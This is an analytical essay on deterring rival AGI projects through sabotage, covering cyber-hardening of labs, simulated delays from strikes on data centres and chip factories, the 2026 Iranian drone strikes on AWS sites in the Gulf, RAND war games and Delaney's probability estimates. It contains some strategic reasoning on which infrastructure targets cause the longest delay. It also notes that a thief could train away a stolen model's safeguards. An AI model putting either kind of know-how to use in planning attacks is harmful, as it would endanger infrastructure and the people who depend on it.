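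RAND's scale concerns the theft of model weights, and a company that prevents theft hasn't necessarily prevented sabotage. The weights are a very large file, so the company can make them hard to steal by limiting how much data leaves its network, even if the thief is already inside. That limit doesn't stop a saboteur, who might only need to corrupt the training data or shut down the cooling at the wrong moment.

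The reverse could also happen. A company might keep good backups of everything and detect tampering quickly, so that sabotage delays it only slightly, while spies continue to read its files. Rivals could then see the danger but do little about it.

### If only missiles are left

*Against racing to AGI* argues that deterrence becomes dangerously unstable once missiles are the only threat left. In its example, a state wrongly believes that its rival is training its most advanced system in a certain data centre, perhaps because the rival has started to hide its work. The state considers firing missiles at the building to keep its threat credible, and so risks nuclear war.

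This can happen even if hardening stops only some attackers. The paper points out that deterrence could become unstable if cyberattack failed for only some of the states that felt threatened, or if it still worked but did too little damage. For example, an American company might be able to keep out Russia's hackers years before it could keep out China's. Russia would then have only missiles left, even though a survey would find the company's defences incomplete.

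The remaining choice is less stark than the argument suggests, because a laboratory can repair its own software but not the electricity company's. Hendrycks has suggested disabling the power plant that serves a data centre. The laboratory's construction firms, chip suppliers and internet providers may also have much weaker security than it does. As the laboratory becomes harder to attack, saboteurs are likely to turn to such targets before missiles. That would be less dangerous than a missile strike, but more dangerous than a quiet attack on a training run, because other people depend on the same electricity.

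It is also uncertain how much an attacker would lose if cyber sabotage stopped working. *Against racing to AGI* notes that very damaging cyberattacks have been rare, even in wars between states with strong cyber forces. Stuxnet, perhaps the best-known success, is estimated to have delayed Iran's nuclear programme by at most two years, and some experts thought even that was too high. AI might make cyber sabotage much more powerful than this record suggests, but defences would then also have to improve more to rule it out.

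Whether hardening against cyberattack makes war more likely depends on how many of the states that would have used cyberattacks would use missiles instead. In an invented example, a frightened state has a 50% chance of launching a cyberattack if it can, and such an attack has a 2% chance of leading to war, so the risk of war is 1%. A missile strike has a 30% chance of leading to war. If hardening rules out cyberattack, the risk of war rises only if the chance of a missile strike is above about 3.3%, which means that more than one in fifteen of the states that would have used a cyberattack fire missiles instead.

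One in fifteen is a small share, so the paper's worry is reasonable. But in the known record of strikes on nuclear programmes, no state bombed a great power's project because covert sabotage had failed. A government that gave up would also leave the rival's project running, with whatever dangers that brings. *Against racing to AGI* leaves open whether deterrence or an unrestrained race carries the greater risk of nuclear war.

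### Should a project harden?

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that hardening makes a company less competitive. This argument is weaker now that AI labour is cheap, because a company that can search its network for a few hundred dollars gives up very little research to do so. The argument holds up better for slow, disruptive measures such as isolating research systems, which OpenAI's pause suggests do set a company back.

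Quick patching would also be poor evidence of the hostile intent inferred when a state hardens its project and refuses to negotiate. The NCSC now tells every organisation in Britain to deal with flaws within hours rather than days, so a company that does so is following ordinary advice. Rivals may not notice the patching until they lose access. An expensive programme to reach level 5 would be more conspicuous, since few organisations need protection against a superpower's best efforts.

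Delaney makes a matching recommendation for people who prefer MAIM to an American race, that companies should not pursue level 5. Other states could then see more of what the projects were doing and would be more likely to succeed with cyberattacks on them, so they would have less reason to use missiles. A company that followed this advice would leave itself open to its government's most capable enemies, and its shareholders, customers and government would all have reason to object.

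The risk of theft is a strong reason to secure model weights. AISI ran its tests with the models' safeguards switched off, and anyone who steals the weights can try to do the same. The version of Astra that OpenAI tested before release refused 91.5% of prohibited requests from users trying to get round its safeguards, but those refusals offer no protection if a thief can train them away. Anthropic warned in May that if a model as capable as Mythos Preview became available without strong safeguards, almost anyone could exploit flawed software cheaply. Leaving weights exposed to keep deterrence stable between two states could therefore arm criminals and smaller states that are not part of it.

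Theft has one stabilising effect, since a rival that can keep stealing the leader's models has less reason to attack. But a state that had relied on theft for years could lose access just as the leader's progress sped up, with little time to build its own programme.

Delaney's advice rules out only level 5, and level 4 might be a workable compromise. It should keep out criminals and the routine operations of foreign intelligence services, but a leading state that made one project its top priority could perhaps still get in. Cyber sabotage would therefore remain possible in an emergency, while ordinary theft would become much harder. Staying at level 4 is difficult when both sides' AI keeps improving. A company that reaches it against this year's attackers might be back at level 3 next year, or might reach level 5 unintentionally if its own models pull ahead.

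## Simulated and actual attacks on data centres: how much delay a strike buys

A state that can no longer break into a rival's network may still be able to destroy the rival's data centres, though at a much greater risk of war. No government has openly attacked another great power's leading AI project, so estimates of how much time a strike would gain have to come from simulation. Iran's attacks on Amazon's data centres in the Persian Gulf in 2026 add some real evidence about how long a damaged site takes to repair.

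### A simulation of strikes on compute

One researcher has simulated attacks on American and Chinese compute. The simulation tracks effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If a new algorithm halves the computing needed to train a given system, the same chips provide twice as much effective compute. The researcher chooses how much effective compute a project would need to reach a milestone, such as superintelligence, and calculates how long a strike would delay that milestone.

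The calculation has three inputs. The first is Romeo Dean's forecast of growth in the world's AI compute. The second is data from the research institute Epoch AI on how that compute is divided between countries and how much of it sits in the largest clusters. Those data are thin for China, so the researcher uses other analysts' estimate that China has about 14% of the world's compute. The researcher lowers this share to 9% by the date of the strike, assuming that the United States will have partly closed off China's imports, smuggling and rented computing. The third input is the AI Futures Project's model of software progress, in which more compute leads to faster discovery of better algorithms, so a project that loses chips also loses some of its ability to improve its algorithms.

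The researcher then compares the forecast with a second one in which a strike has removed part of the compute. The delay is the time between the milestone dates in the two forecasts.

| Strike | What the attacker destroys | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | The largest data centres or the chip supply, but not both | Hitting data centres causes little delay, even at 90% destruction; hitting chip supply can cause nearly ten times as much, if it comes early |
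| Medium | Both, once | The longest possible delay grows only a little, but later strikes remain useful |
| Maximal | Both, and then 90% of new compute every month | The longest delays |

No attack in the last year before superintelligence caused a delay of more than three years in any of these scenarios. The researcher's summary advises readers to think of a physical attack as a delay of roughly one to five years, but that range also covers earlier attacks. The upper end presumably comes from early attacks on chip factories. A single strike on data centres alone may cause a delay of less than about a year. A government that waits for strong evidence of a breakthrough should therefore expect a delay of three years at most, and much less unless it is willing to fight a long campaign.

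### Why new chips make up for lost ones

The small effect of hitting data centres alone is surprising until one compares what the attacker destroys with what the owner was about to install. Suppose a country has 100 units of AI compute and its stock grows 2.5-fold a year. A strike destroys 90 units but leaves the supply of chips intact. The country was going to add 150 units in the next year anyway, and these still arrive. After *t* years its stock is

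$$100 \times 2.5^{t} - 90$$

which returns to 100 after about eight months.

| Time since the strike | Stock without the strike | Stock after the strike | How far behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 10 | 30 months |
| 6 months | 158 | 68 | 11 months |
| 1 year | 250 | 160 | 6 months |
| 2 years | 625 | 535 | 2 months |

The last column shows how far the country's compute is behind its no-strike schedule. After two years, it is two months behind. The loss stays at 90 units while the country's total compute grows.

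These figures slightly understate the damage, because chips that arrive later don't make up for the computing lost in the meantime. A project that needed one more year's worth of computing when the strike came would finish about five months late, which is still a very short delay for a strike that destroys nine tenths of a great power's AI compute.

If the attacker also removes 90% of all new supply, the country stays at a tenth of its planned compute and remains 30 months behind for as long as the attacks continue. This is why chip factories matter so much in the simulation, and why its maximal strike causes the longest delays. The project still advances, however. If better algorithms also triple each year what a chip can achieve, a tenfold loss of hardware amounts to about 14 months of overall progress instead of 30, provided that software research continues at its old pace. It would probably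 slow somewhat, since researchers need chips to test their ideas.

The world has perhaps ten or fewer factories that make or package the most advanced chips, so an attacker would have few targets. But a project needs the factories less as it approaches its goal. The table shows how much of the compute needed for a breakthrough has yet to arrive, assuming the same 2.5-fold growth.

| Time until the breakthrough | Share of the compute still to come |
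|---|---|
| 3 years | 94% |
| 2 years | 84% |
| 1 year | 60% |
| 6 months | 37% |
| 1 month | 7% |

An attack on chip supply three years ahead would deprive the project of almost everything it needs. The same attack a month ahead would barely matter, so the attacker would have to hit the data centres themselves.

A government can also make up for lost compute by taking it from other users. In the simulation, the government gives 90% of the surviving compute to the leading laboratory, which stops serving customers and uses all its compute for research. This nearly cancels the effect of a medium strike. For example, suppose the leading company had a quarter of the country's AI compute before the strike and, as the simulation assumes, spent 37% of it on customers. It would then have had about 16% of the national total for research. If a strike destroys 80% of the country's compute and the company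 receives 90% of the rest, it has 18% of the original total for research, slightly more than before.

Lighter attacks could backfire. For example, a Chinese blockade of Taiwan might frighten Washington into giving one American laboratory more compute than it would ever have had in peacetime. But hospitals, banks and ordinary businesses would lose most of the AI services they had come to rely on.

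### The point of futility

Let *D*(*t*) be the number of months of delay that a strike at date *t* would cause, *v* the value of one month to the attacker, and *c* the cost of the strike, including the risk of war. The strike is worthwhile only while

$$v \times D(t) > c$$

The point of futility is the date after which a strike would no longer cause enough delay to justify its risks. It comes earlier for more dangerous means of attack, because the minimum delay that would justify them, *c*, is longer. Suppose the delay that any strike would cause falls steadily from 36 months today to zero in three years. A government that would fire missiles only to gain at least two years should not use them after the first year. If it would accept the risks of covert sabotage to gain two weeks, sabotage remains worthwhile until two weeks before the end of the three years.

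Four developments make a strike futile sooner. First, the developer copies the model weights to other sites, which limits the damage from a strike even during training. If the developer stores a checkpoint elsewhere every day, destroying the data centre delays the project by at most one day's training, plus the time needed to find other chips.

The project also keeps its algorithms. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given system to a third each year, a surviving tenth of the hardware could do the original job after about two years without any new chips. *Against racing to AGI* predicts that progress in algorithms, hardware and distributed training will eventually make big data centres unnecessary, even for work beyond the current frontier. An attacker could then no longer stop the project by destroying a small number of buildings.

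Dispersal has a similar effect sooner. Suppose an attacker can destroy ten sites before the defender stops it. A country with all its AI compute in ten sites would lose all of it. If the compute were spread equally across forty sites, the country would lose a quarter and, at 2.5-fold growth, recover its old level in under three months. Burying sites reduces the number an attacker can destroy. But training across distant sites requires fast links between them, every extra site needs guards and trustworthy staff, and forty data centres may still depend on the same power grid or on chips from the same factory in Taiwan.

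The last development is that the system goes into use. If, for illustration, a company needs 100,000 chips to train a system but only 50 to run a copy, a surviving site with 5,000 chips could run a hundred copies, and some of them could work on the next system. If the company has been selling access to the system, it will already have copies in data centres around the world, some in countries the attacker does not want to fight.

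The value of a month, *v*, may fall as well. An attacker might want time to reach an agreement or to make AI safer, but the attack makes both less likely. The victim would have good reason to move its project into hidden, fortified sites under military control and to concentrate on capabilities that would prevent a second attack. If the attacker demanded inspections under threat of more strikes, the victim would be under great pressure to cheat. For these reasons, the simulation's author thinks that the delay from physical strikes is of poor quality. Three years of delay after a strike might be worth less than one year agreed between the two states.

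### The best time comes before the evidence

An early strike does the most damage for the fewest targets, but at that stage a rival's chip purchases are still ambiguous evidence. By the time the rival has a system that obviously threatens others, it has already installed most of the chips it needs. In the notation used earlier, an attack on chip supply probably becomes futile (*f*) before the evidence would justify it (*e*). Fuhrmann and Kreps found the same pattern in attacks on nuclear programmes.

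But a longer delay isn't always worth more, because most projects that look alarming three years ahead may come to nothing. Suppose a government thinks a rival's project has a 10% chance of success. Attacking its chip supply now would delay it by 48 months. In two years, the government will have either ruled out success or raised its estimate to 80%, and a strike on the data centres would then delay the project by 18 months. These figures imply a one in eight chance that the estimate will rise to 80%.

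| | Attack now | Wait and attack only if the news is bad |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of starting a conflict | 100% | 12.5% |
| Average delay to a project that would have succeeded | 4.8 months | 1.8 months |

Attacking now gains more than twice as much useful delay as attacking in two years, but makes a conflict eight times as likely. Waiting is therefore better unless a government thinks it can attack at little risk. Since attacking another nuclear power is very risky, losing the early opportunity should trouble leaders less than the simulated delays alone suggest. A government that waits must still be able to attack two years later, when it may have to hit far more sites.

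The simulation's author expects an effective campaign to involve at least several dozen targets, some with several buildings that an attacker would have to hit separately. Mazarr counts hundreds of targets in each country, but this estimate includes only the most important clusters and factories. Destroying even several dozen would be extremely difficult against a nuclear power, and the author considers a Chinese first strike almost infeasible. China would have more targets to destroy than the United States, and its forces are less able to reach them. It would also damage its own supply of Nvidia chips, both legal and smuggled, by attacking the factories that make them. If the United States then retaliated proportionately, China could end up further behind than before.

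By these estimates, the United States could do more damage to China's AI industry than China could do to America's. This is awkward for MAIM, which relies on the state that is behind to deter the leader. The threat of missiles would also need to be replaced after a few years, because a state that kept racing despite the damage would eventually succeed. Deterrence might not need missiles if cheaper means, such as cyberattacks, can cause comparable delays, but the simulation did not test those means.

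### What would change the estimates

The simulation assumes that the victim will spend whatever is needed to stay on its original schedule. But private investors might refuse to pay for new data centres while missiles are destroying the existing ones, and insurers might refuse to cover them. That loss of confidence would do more lasting harm than the strike itself. If the strike in the earlier example also halved the supply of new compute, the country would need more than 13 months to regain its old level of compute instead of eight, and after two years it would be 11 months behind schedule instead of two months.

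But a government that saw AI as vital to national survival could replace the investors, and an attack is good evidence that a rival sees it that way. Whether spending falls or even rises probably depends on whether the victim's leaders already take superintelligence seriously. A strike might end the boom in a country whose companies were only following the market, but such a country was the least likely to have been seeking dominance.

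Some of what a data centre needs can't be bought quickly. American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) describes electricity as the main limit on building American data centres, and reports an estimate that 60% of the capacity planned for 2027 was at a standstill in May 2026. A country in that position might have new chips but no power to run them. An attack that destroyed substations and cooling plants along with the chips could therefore cause a longer delay than the 2.5-fold example implies. The best protection is a complete duplicate of each data centre, including its AI hardware. But American Security Project notes that demand for AI compute already exceeds supply, so a company that paid for a duplicate would be tempted to use it for research rather than keep it in reserve.

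The simulation covers only attacks on compute. A real campaign might also hit power stations, corrupt training data or kill researchers, and the combined delay could be longer. On the other hand, the simulation assumes that the attacker destroys as much compute as it intends to. It also assumes that AI will speed up AI research as the project nears superintelligence. If software improves more slowly, the victim depends more on chips and a strike delays it for longer. The three-year ceiling therefore depends on these assumptions, but the main reason for it, the speed at which new compute arrives, doesn't depend on the more speculative ones.

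### The attacks on Amazon's data centres

Iranian drones hit data centres belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud computing company, a day into Iran's war with the United States and Israel. American Security Project calls this the first publicly confirmed military attack on data centres capable of running AI. Iranian state media said the strikes were meant to find out whether the sites supported American military and intelligence work.

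AWS said that drones had "directly struck" two of its data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and that another drone had landed near a third data centre, in Bahrain. Fortune (2026) reports that the strikes damaged the buildings and cut off power, and that water used to put out fires caused further damage. About 60 services failed, according to 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*.

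The strikes may have disabled only a small number of computers. According to the Czech report *Íránské drony vyřadily datová centra Amazonu* (Centrum.cz), which relays Business Insider's reporting on an internal AWS document, 14 racks of servers were out of operation in the worst-hit Dubai building and five more were affected. A large AI data centre has thousands of racks. But the building also had serious structural damage, water inside and no working cooling, and engineers had to deal with all of this before customers could safely return.

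AWS divides each region into availability zones, which are groups of data centres, so that if one zone has a fire or loses power, the others can take over. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that the first strikes disabled two of the three zones in the UAE at once, so the usual recovery plans failed. The designers had prepared for accidents, which rarely hit two zones on the same day, but an enemy can deliberately hit both.

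Further attacks then interrupted the repairs. The National's *AWS Bahrain operations disrupted for second time this month* (2026) describes a disruption on 23 March, after which AWS again asked customers to move their work to other regions. In April a second zone in Bahrain failed and the whole Bahrain region became unavailable. At the end of the month, AWS still listed 37 UAE services as disrupted and expected repairs to take several more months, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026). The closure of the Strait of Hormuz also made importing heavy electrical and cooling equipment slower and more expensive, according to Centrum.cz.

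In mid-September, six and a half months after the first strikes, AWS announced that it could not restore access to its Bahrain region or to one of its three UAE zones. The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers* reports that the company had exhausted every option for recovering the remaining customer data in Bahrain. AWS was still working on the other two UAE zones, where it was replacing equipment, and promised its next update on Bahrain in early 2027. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026) describes the loss of customer data in both countries as permanent.

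Many customers recovered much faster than the buildings. Careem, a ride-hailing and delivery company, moved its systems to another region overnight and announced the next day that its services were fully back. Most customers in the Bahrain region had left before it failed in April. These customers lost days or weeks of work and some money, but those who had kept their only copy of some data in an affected zone lost it permanently.

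This supports the simulation on one point, that repairing a particular data centre can take far longer than replacing its computing elsewhere. The damage to a site is therefore a poor guide to how long a strike delays a project that can move. *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports the losses alongside the $220 billion that Amazon planned to spend on infrastructure in 2026. Amazon as a whole was adding capacity far faster than Iran could destroy it with a few drones.

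The renewed attacks in March and April resemble a very small version of the maximal strike. Customers could still use AWS's Bahrain region after the first drone attack, but they lost access after later attacks damaged a second zone. AWS has postponed its next update on the region until nearly a year after the first attack. A few repeated strikes can evidently keep a region out of service for a long time, at least when it is weakly defended.

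### What changed after the attacks

EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026) reports that construction generally continued on Gulf AI projects worth more than $100 billion, despite intermittent fighting and a sharp rise in insurance costs. Some projects were delayed, but partly because of worldwide competition for equipment. The American government increased its commitment in July by allowing the two main Emirati AI computing companies, G42 and Core42, to buy advanced American chips without a licence until April 2027, according to EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war* (2026).

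The simulation's assumption that a strike won't frighten off investors held up reasonably well after this limited attack, but stronger attacks could still deter them. In March, Iran's Revolutionary Guards published a list of 18 companies as possible targets. In October, the speaker of Iran's parliament threatened anyone in the region who gave money, land or energy to AI companies that he accused of helping Iran's enemies. One consultant told EnterpriseAM that the Middle East had been among the strongest markets for data centres at the start of the year, but said "we need to wait and see."

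Governments and companies have put more effort into making their sites harder to find and destroy. The largest change is to a planned 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, one of the biggest outside the United States. The original plan put the whole campus on one site of ten square miles. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* reports that most of it will now probably be split into data centres across the country, some of them underground. Officials were considering mountain sites for the most sensitive military data, and the redesign includes missile and drone interceptors, jamming equipment, stronger concrete and extra power and cooling. The plan wasn't final, and G42, which leads the project, said only that work was progressing as planned.

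Nobody has published the cost, size or opening dates of the underground sites that interest the UAE, so its interest doesn't refute Hendrycks and Khoja's view that frontier data centres are hard to bury. But it suggests that a rich government would consider trying after only a few drone strikes. A great power that had just lost most of its compute would have a much stronger reason to try.

Officials began their review soon after the first attacks, but six months later they still had no final plan. Meanwhile, construction of the campus's first phase, a $30 billion cluster called Stargate UAE, continued on the original site with some added protection. In April, Iran's armed forces had released a video threatening Stargate UAE and showing its location, near an air base that hosts American troops and that Iran had attacked during the war. The most valuable buildings will therefore stand on a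 known site for years while the safer ones are still being built, which gives Iran a reason to attack early.

Keeping a data centre's location secret costs less than fortifying the building. Oracle has kept opening data centres in the UAE and Saudi Arabia, but one of its executives said in October that the company was "reluctant to explain where they all are" (The National, *Oracle opening more data centres in UAE and Saudi Arabia*, 2026). Secrecy might protect a medium-sized data centre from drones for a while, but it would do much less for a gigawatt campus, which satellites can see. The executive also described growing interest in a "digital embassy", an arrangement that lets a government or company move its data and services to another country while keeping legal control of them.

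*The Infrastructure of AI Is a Weapon Now*, an August 2026 commentary by Natalie Balents, notes that more than 300 data centres stand close together in three counties of northern Virginia. The Pentagon's next cloud contract is meant to spread computing over more places, but Balents finds that the Pentagon has not yet planned missile defence for AI data centres. Companies built in Virginia for its land, power and fast connections, and it would be expensive to give these up to protect against an attack that may never come.

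### From the Gulf to a great power's AI project

The Gulf sites were ordinary commercial data centres. *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* lists banking, payments, ride-sharing, food delivery and business software among the services that failed. The American military uses AWS to run an unclassified version of Anthropic's Claude, but it has not disclosed whether the attacks affected that service. As far as anyone has reported, no company was training a frontier system in the buildings, so the attacks provide no measure of how long a strike would delay AI research.

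Moving a ride-hailing service is also much easier than moving a frontier training run. Careem needed a modest amount of room in other existing data centres. A leading AI project would need tens or hundreds of thousands of advanced chips in one place, with enough power to run them, and other customers would already be using almost every such site. The project's government might clear those customers out within days, which no government did for Careem. Without such help, the project might wait months even if its weights and algorithms were safe.

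Politically, the cases have even less in common. Iran was already at war with the United States and was retaliating for air raids, so its attack can't show whether a government at peace would start a war over a rival's AI, or how the rival would respond. The UAE and Bahrain have no nuclear weapons, and the American company that owned the buildings had no military. A Chinese missile strike on a data centre in Virginia would hit the territory of a nuclear power, near the Pentagon, and American leaders would have to decide within hours whether more missiles were coming.

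## War games and expert estimates

No government has yet had to decide whether to attack another great power's leading AI project. Researchers have studied the decision by having people act it out in war games and by estimating how likely each step towards an attack is.

In a war game, players act as officials in an invented crisis and decide what to do as it unfolds. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* points out that players bring professional beliefs and attitudes to risk that might never come up in an interview. Their decisions have consequences within the game, which arguably makes it more realistic than a survey. When researchers run a game only once or twice, much of its value comes from learning how and why the players made their decisions, so the discussion afterwards is an essential part of the method.

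A game about strikes on AI can show which options officials think of, what they ask to know first and what persuades them to act. It is a poor guide to how often a real government would attack. Suppose ten groups play the same crisis and three recommend an attack. The share of all similar groups that would recommend one could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 65%. Even if the true share were 30%, a crisis with a 5% chance of happening would add only 1.5 percentage points to the overall chance of an attack.

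The results of a war game also depend heavily on what the designers tell the players. In a simulated border crisis that War on the Rocks describes, two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, avoided war both before and after the organisers gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons. The players set their own aims in both runs. In a third run, Red received an order to settle the dispute on its own terms, so that run could not test whether Red would choose that aim itself. Similarly, a game that tells players China will have AGI in a year cannot test whether they would misjudge the timing, as Kennedy's advisers did with China's bomb.

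### RAND's exercises

RAND runs a series of games about AGI crises called Infinite Potential, with scenarios including Robot Insurgency and Cyber Surprise. Rich Girven of RAND describes them as a way to bring structured feedback to a still largely speculative field of policy. According to *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), the participants act as the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the American president. They consider courses of action from their staffs and recommend one to the president. A simulated national security adviser leads the discussion.

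RAND ran Robot Insurgency only four times. It ran a scenario about biological threats ten times, with 119 participants in total (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026, *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*). The dozen or so people in each run talked for hours and influenced each other's views, so the ten runs are closer to ten independent observations than to 119.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a scenario about a race between states. RAND ran it six times. Participants first learned from American intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American AI company asked for government support because it had crossed a performance threshold that it claimed was AGI.

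The second turn reverses the American position. At first the United States seems to have one last year to prevent a Chinese monopoly. If the company is right, the United States now has a monopoly that China's programme threatens to end. Burdette and Demelash think an attack is relatively more likely in the second situation. But a committee would see itself as defending a monopoly only if it believed the company, and Predd and colleagues report that participants discussed how to judge both the company's claim and China's timetable.

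Participants often wanted to speed up American AI with more capital and looser energy regulations. Some suggested giving laboratories access to sensitive or even classified data. They also wanted the government to be able to find out quickly whether reaching AGI first would bring a lasting advantage. That question affected how seriously they considered measures that might help American AI but could make a crisis with China more dangerous.

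They were also divided over AI safety. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to counter China's progress or accelerate America's. Those who emphasised safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with China. Countering China's progress could mean anything from tighter chip controls to sabotage, so the first group did not necessarily support an attack. The split suggests that two governments with the same intelligence could respond very differently, depending on whether their leaders thought a rival's AI or AI in general was the greater danger.

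All the participants were advising the American president, so the exercise can't show how China would interpret their measures. If the United States started giving its laboratories access to classified data in response to a Chinese programme that was going to fail, China might reasonably conclude that it was running out of time.

The participants' advice depended on how much time they thought remained, but these six runs don't measure how strongly a date affects the willingness to attack. An experiment could measure this by changing only the date, for example by telling three groups that China needs 12 months and three that it needs 36. If three of the six groups would recommend an attack whatever the date, chance alone would put all three under the same date one time in ten. So even if every group given one date recommended an attack and no group given the other did, that would be weak evidence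 that dates matter. RAND would need many more runs to detect a moderate effect.

### Delaney's 25%

Delaney gets his 25% estimate for MAIM by multiplying his probabilities for three steps: China expects to become nearly powerless (70%), its attacks delay American AI by at least six months (60%), and the United States backs down (60%). He defines "nearly powerless" as the fall of the Communist Party or the end of China's status as a great power.

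Most discussion of these figures concerns the 25%, but they also imply probabilities for the other outcomes.

| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| China does not expect to become nearly powerless | 30% |
| China expects it, but does not delay American AI by six months | 28% |
| China delays American AI, and the United States backs down | 25% |
| China delays American AI, and the United States does not back down | 17% |

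The last two rows add up to a 42% chance of an effective Chinese attack on an American project. In two fifths of those cases, the attack leads to a confrontation that neither side has agreed to end. A government that relied on MAIM would be hoping for the 25% outcome, but it would also have to accept the risk of such a confrontation.

Changing one figure and leaving the others alone moves the 25% as follows.

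| Step that changes | Result at 30% | Result at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| China expects to become nearly powerless | 11% | 32% |
| China attacks and causes the delay | 13% | 38% |
| The United States backs down | 13% | 38% |

No single change brings the result to 50%, which would require a probability of about 79% at every step. Raising the second or third step to 90% increases the total equally, but the two changes have opposite effects on the danger. The chance of an unresolved confrontation rises from 17% to 25% if China becomes 90% likely to attack, but falls to 4% if the United States becomes 90% likely to back down.

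Delaney's second step counts only attacks that happen. His calculation therefore leaves out the case in which the United States expects an attack and decides not to race, which would be MAIM's greatest success. He does note that if the American government thought an attack was very likely and expected to end up backing down, its best strategy might be not to race, or at least not to race visibly. The 25% is better read as the chance that sabotage works once it begins, rather than the chance that the threat of it deters racing.

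### The reasons behind the figures

On the first step, Delaney expects China's leaders to become much more aware of AI as its effects become obvious. But he thinks influential people in China are more sceptical than their American counterparts that today's language models can lead to superintelligence. If they stay sceptical and are wrong, China could be working on other methods when the American breakthrough comes. A commenter on Delaney's essay found 70% too high for a different reason. The commenter argued that China's leaders are ageing party officials who will find superintelligence outlandish, and that technology executives can always assure them that Chinese AI is only slightly behind.

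The second step depends on what China thinks the United States would do with its advantage. Delaney distinguishes a decisive strategic advantage from an overwhelming one, which would let its holder win with negligible losses. With only a decisive advantage, the United States could defeat China but might lose cities or valuable trade, so it might prefer to leave China alone. China might doubt that it would be left alone, since the United States has sometimes overthrown governments it saw as threats.

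Delaney expects strikes on American soil to seem less outlandish if the United States and China are already fighting over Taiwan, so his 60% estimate is an average of a lower figure for peacetime and a higher one for war. Of the 16 attacks on nuclear programs that Fuhrmann and Kreps studied, 14 took place during wars, which is consistent with his view. A war over Taiwan could therefore open a window of opportunity even if neither side's AI had changed.

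He also notes that the United States doesn't seem able to recognise a strike by China's long-range missiles as non-nuclear, so American commanders might think a nuclear attack had begun. That risk would make China more reluctant to use missiles if its cyberattacks stopped working, which strengthens the case for using the cyberattacks while they still work.

Whether the United States would back down may depend on what China offers in return. Delaney thinks that if China sabotaged American projects while racing ahead with its own, the United States would probably escalate. If China were frightened enough to attack, it would probably accept limits on its own AI too, which would make it easier for an American president to stop. The president could even say the United States was stopping because of its own concerns about safety. But China has a history of issuing "final warnings" that came to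 little, so American leaders may think it is bluffing until the damage is serious.

Delaney's third figure also relies on public opinion. He believes Americans care much more about avoiding nuclear war than about gaining a decisive advantage, though he adds that public opinion may have little influence on foreign policy in the short term. A survey experiment could test his belief about Americans' priorities by giving people different versions of a crisis. With two versions and about 400 people reading each, it could usually detect a ten-point difference in support, which no affordable number of war games could do. But people answering in peacetime may not know how they would feel after an attack had killed Americans, and the public would probably hear about covert sabotage only after the government had chosen its response.

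### Are the steps independent?

Delaney's three probabilities can be multiplied even if the steps aren't "largely independent", as he calls them. If the second figure is the probability of the second step given the first, and the third is the probability of the third step given the first two, the product of all three figures is the probability that every step happens, however closely the steps are connected. The product can be wrong if an analyst estimates each step without assuming that the earlier ones have happened.

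Delaney's figures for the three steps, 70%, 60% and 60%, could be averages over two equally likely futures. In the first, the danger from American AI is obvious to everyone, and each step has a 90% chance. In the second, the danger is unclear, and the steps have chances of 50%, 30% and 30%. The chance of the whole sequence is then 73% in the first future and under 5% in the second, an average of 39%. An analyst who properly accounted for the earlier steps would have put the second step at 69% and the third at 81%, because a Chinese attack is evidence for the first future.

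The connection could also lower the result if the United States is least willing to stop in the future that frightens China most, because that is where the United States is closest to winning. Swapping the two futures' chances for the third step leaves the averages unchanged but gives 19% for the sequence. Both kinds of connection are plausible, so the 25% could be noticeably too high or too low even if each separate estimate is reasonable.

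The figures may also move together when policy changes. If the United States publicly committed itself to severe retaliation, its chance of backing down might fall to 30%, which alone would reduce the result to 13%. China would presumably also become less willing to attack. If the chance of an effective attack fell to 40%, the result would be 8%. The chance of an unresolved confrontation would rise slightly, from 17% to 20%, because the lower chance of an attack would not fully offset the higher chance that the United States would stand firm. The commitment would reduce that risk only if it brought the chance of an effective attack below about 34%.

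Another reader of Delaney's essay puts the probabilities of the three steps at 90%, 95% and 70% for milder sabotage, which multiply to about 60%. For extreme attacks, the reader lowers the second figure to 20%, which gives about 13% (the reader wrote 17%). The reader considers the steps highly correlated because China would be unlikely to continue cyberattacks that were not working. The reader also thinks China would not have to fear losing everything before trying mild sabotage, because its habit of seeking parity with the United States would be motive enough.

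This reader expects a few years of low-level sabotage with no obvious moment for either side to escalate. The sabotage would end when the projects became too well protected or training became cheap enough to hide, and China would then speed up its own project instead. If better methods cut the cost of training a given system by two-thirds each year, a run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $4 million in five years. The forecast contradicts the fear that protecting projects against cyberattack will lead to missile strikes, though it is only one person's judgement.

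### Why the estimates disagree

Burdette and Demelash consider preventive war over AGI unlikely in absolute terms. Delaney's figures imply a 42% chance of an effective attack, but much of the gap comes from definitions. A covert cyber campaign that delays American AI for six months counts fully in Delaney's estimate, yet both governments might try hard to avoid calling it a war. Definitions also make a large difference in the second reader's figures, where multiplying just the first two gives an 86% chance of some Chinese sabotage and an 18% chance of an extreme attack.

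The estimates also describe different scenarios. Delaney assumes an American project is on course to be the only one with superintelligence and asks how China would respond. Burdette and Demelash leave open whether AI will keep improving quickly. If there were only a 30% chance of a race like the one Delaney describes, his 42% would contribute about 13 percentage points to the overall probability of an attack. He also makes China the attacker, because it is behind, whereas the RAND analysis finds an attack by the leader relatively more likely. Adding the chances of both kinds of attack would give a higher total than either estimate alone.

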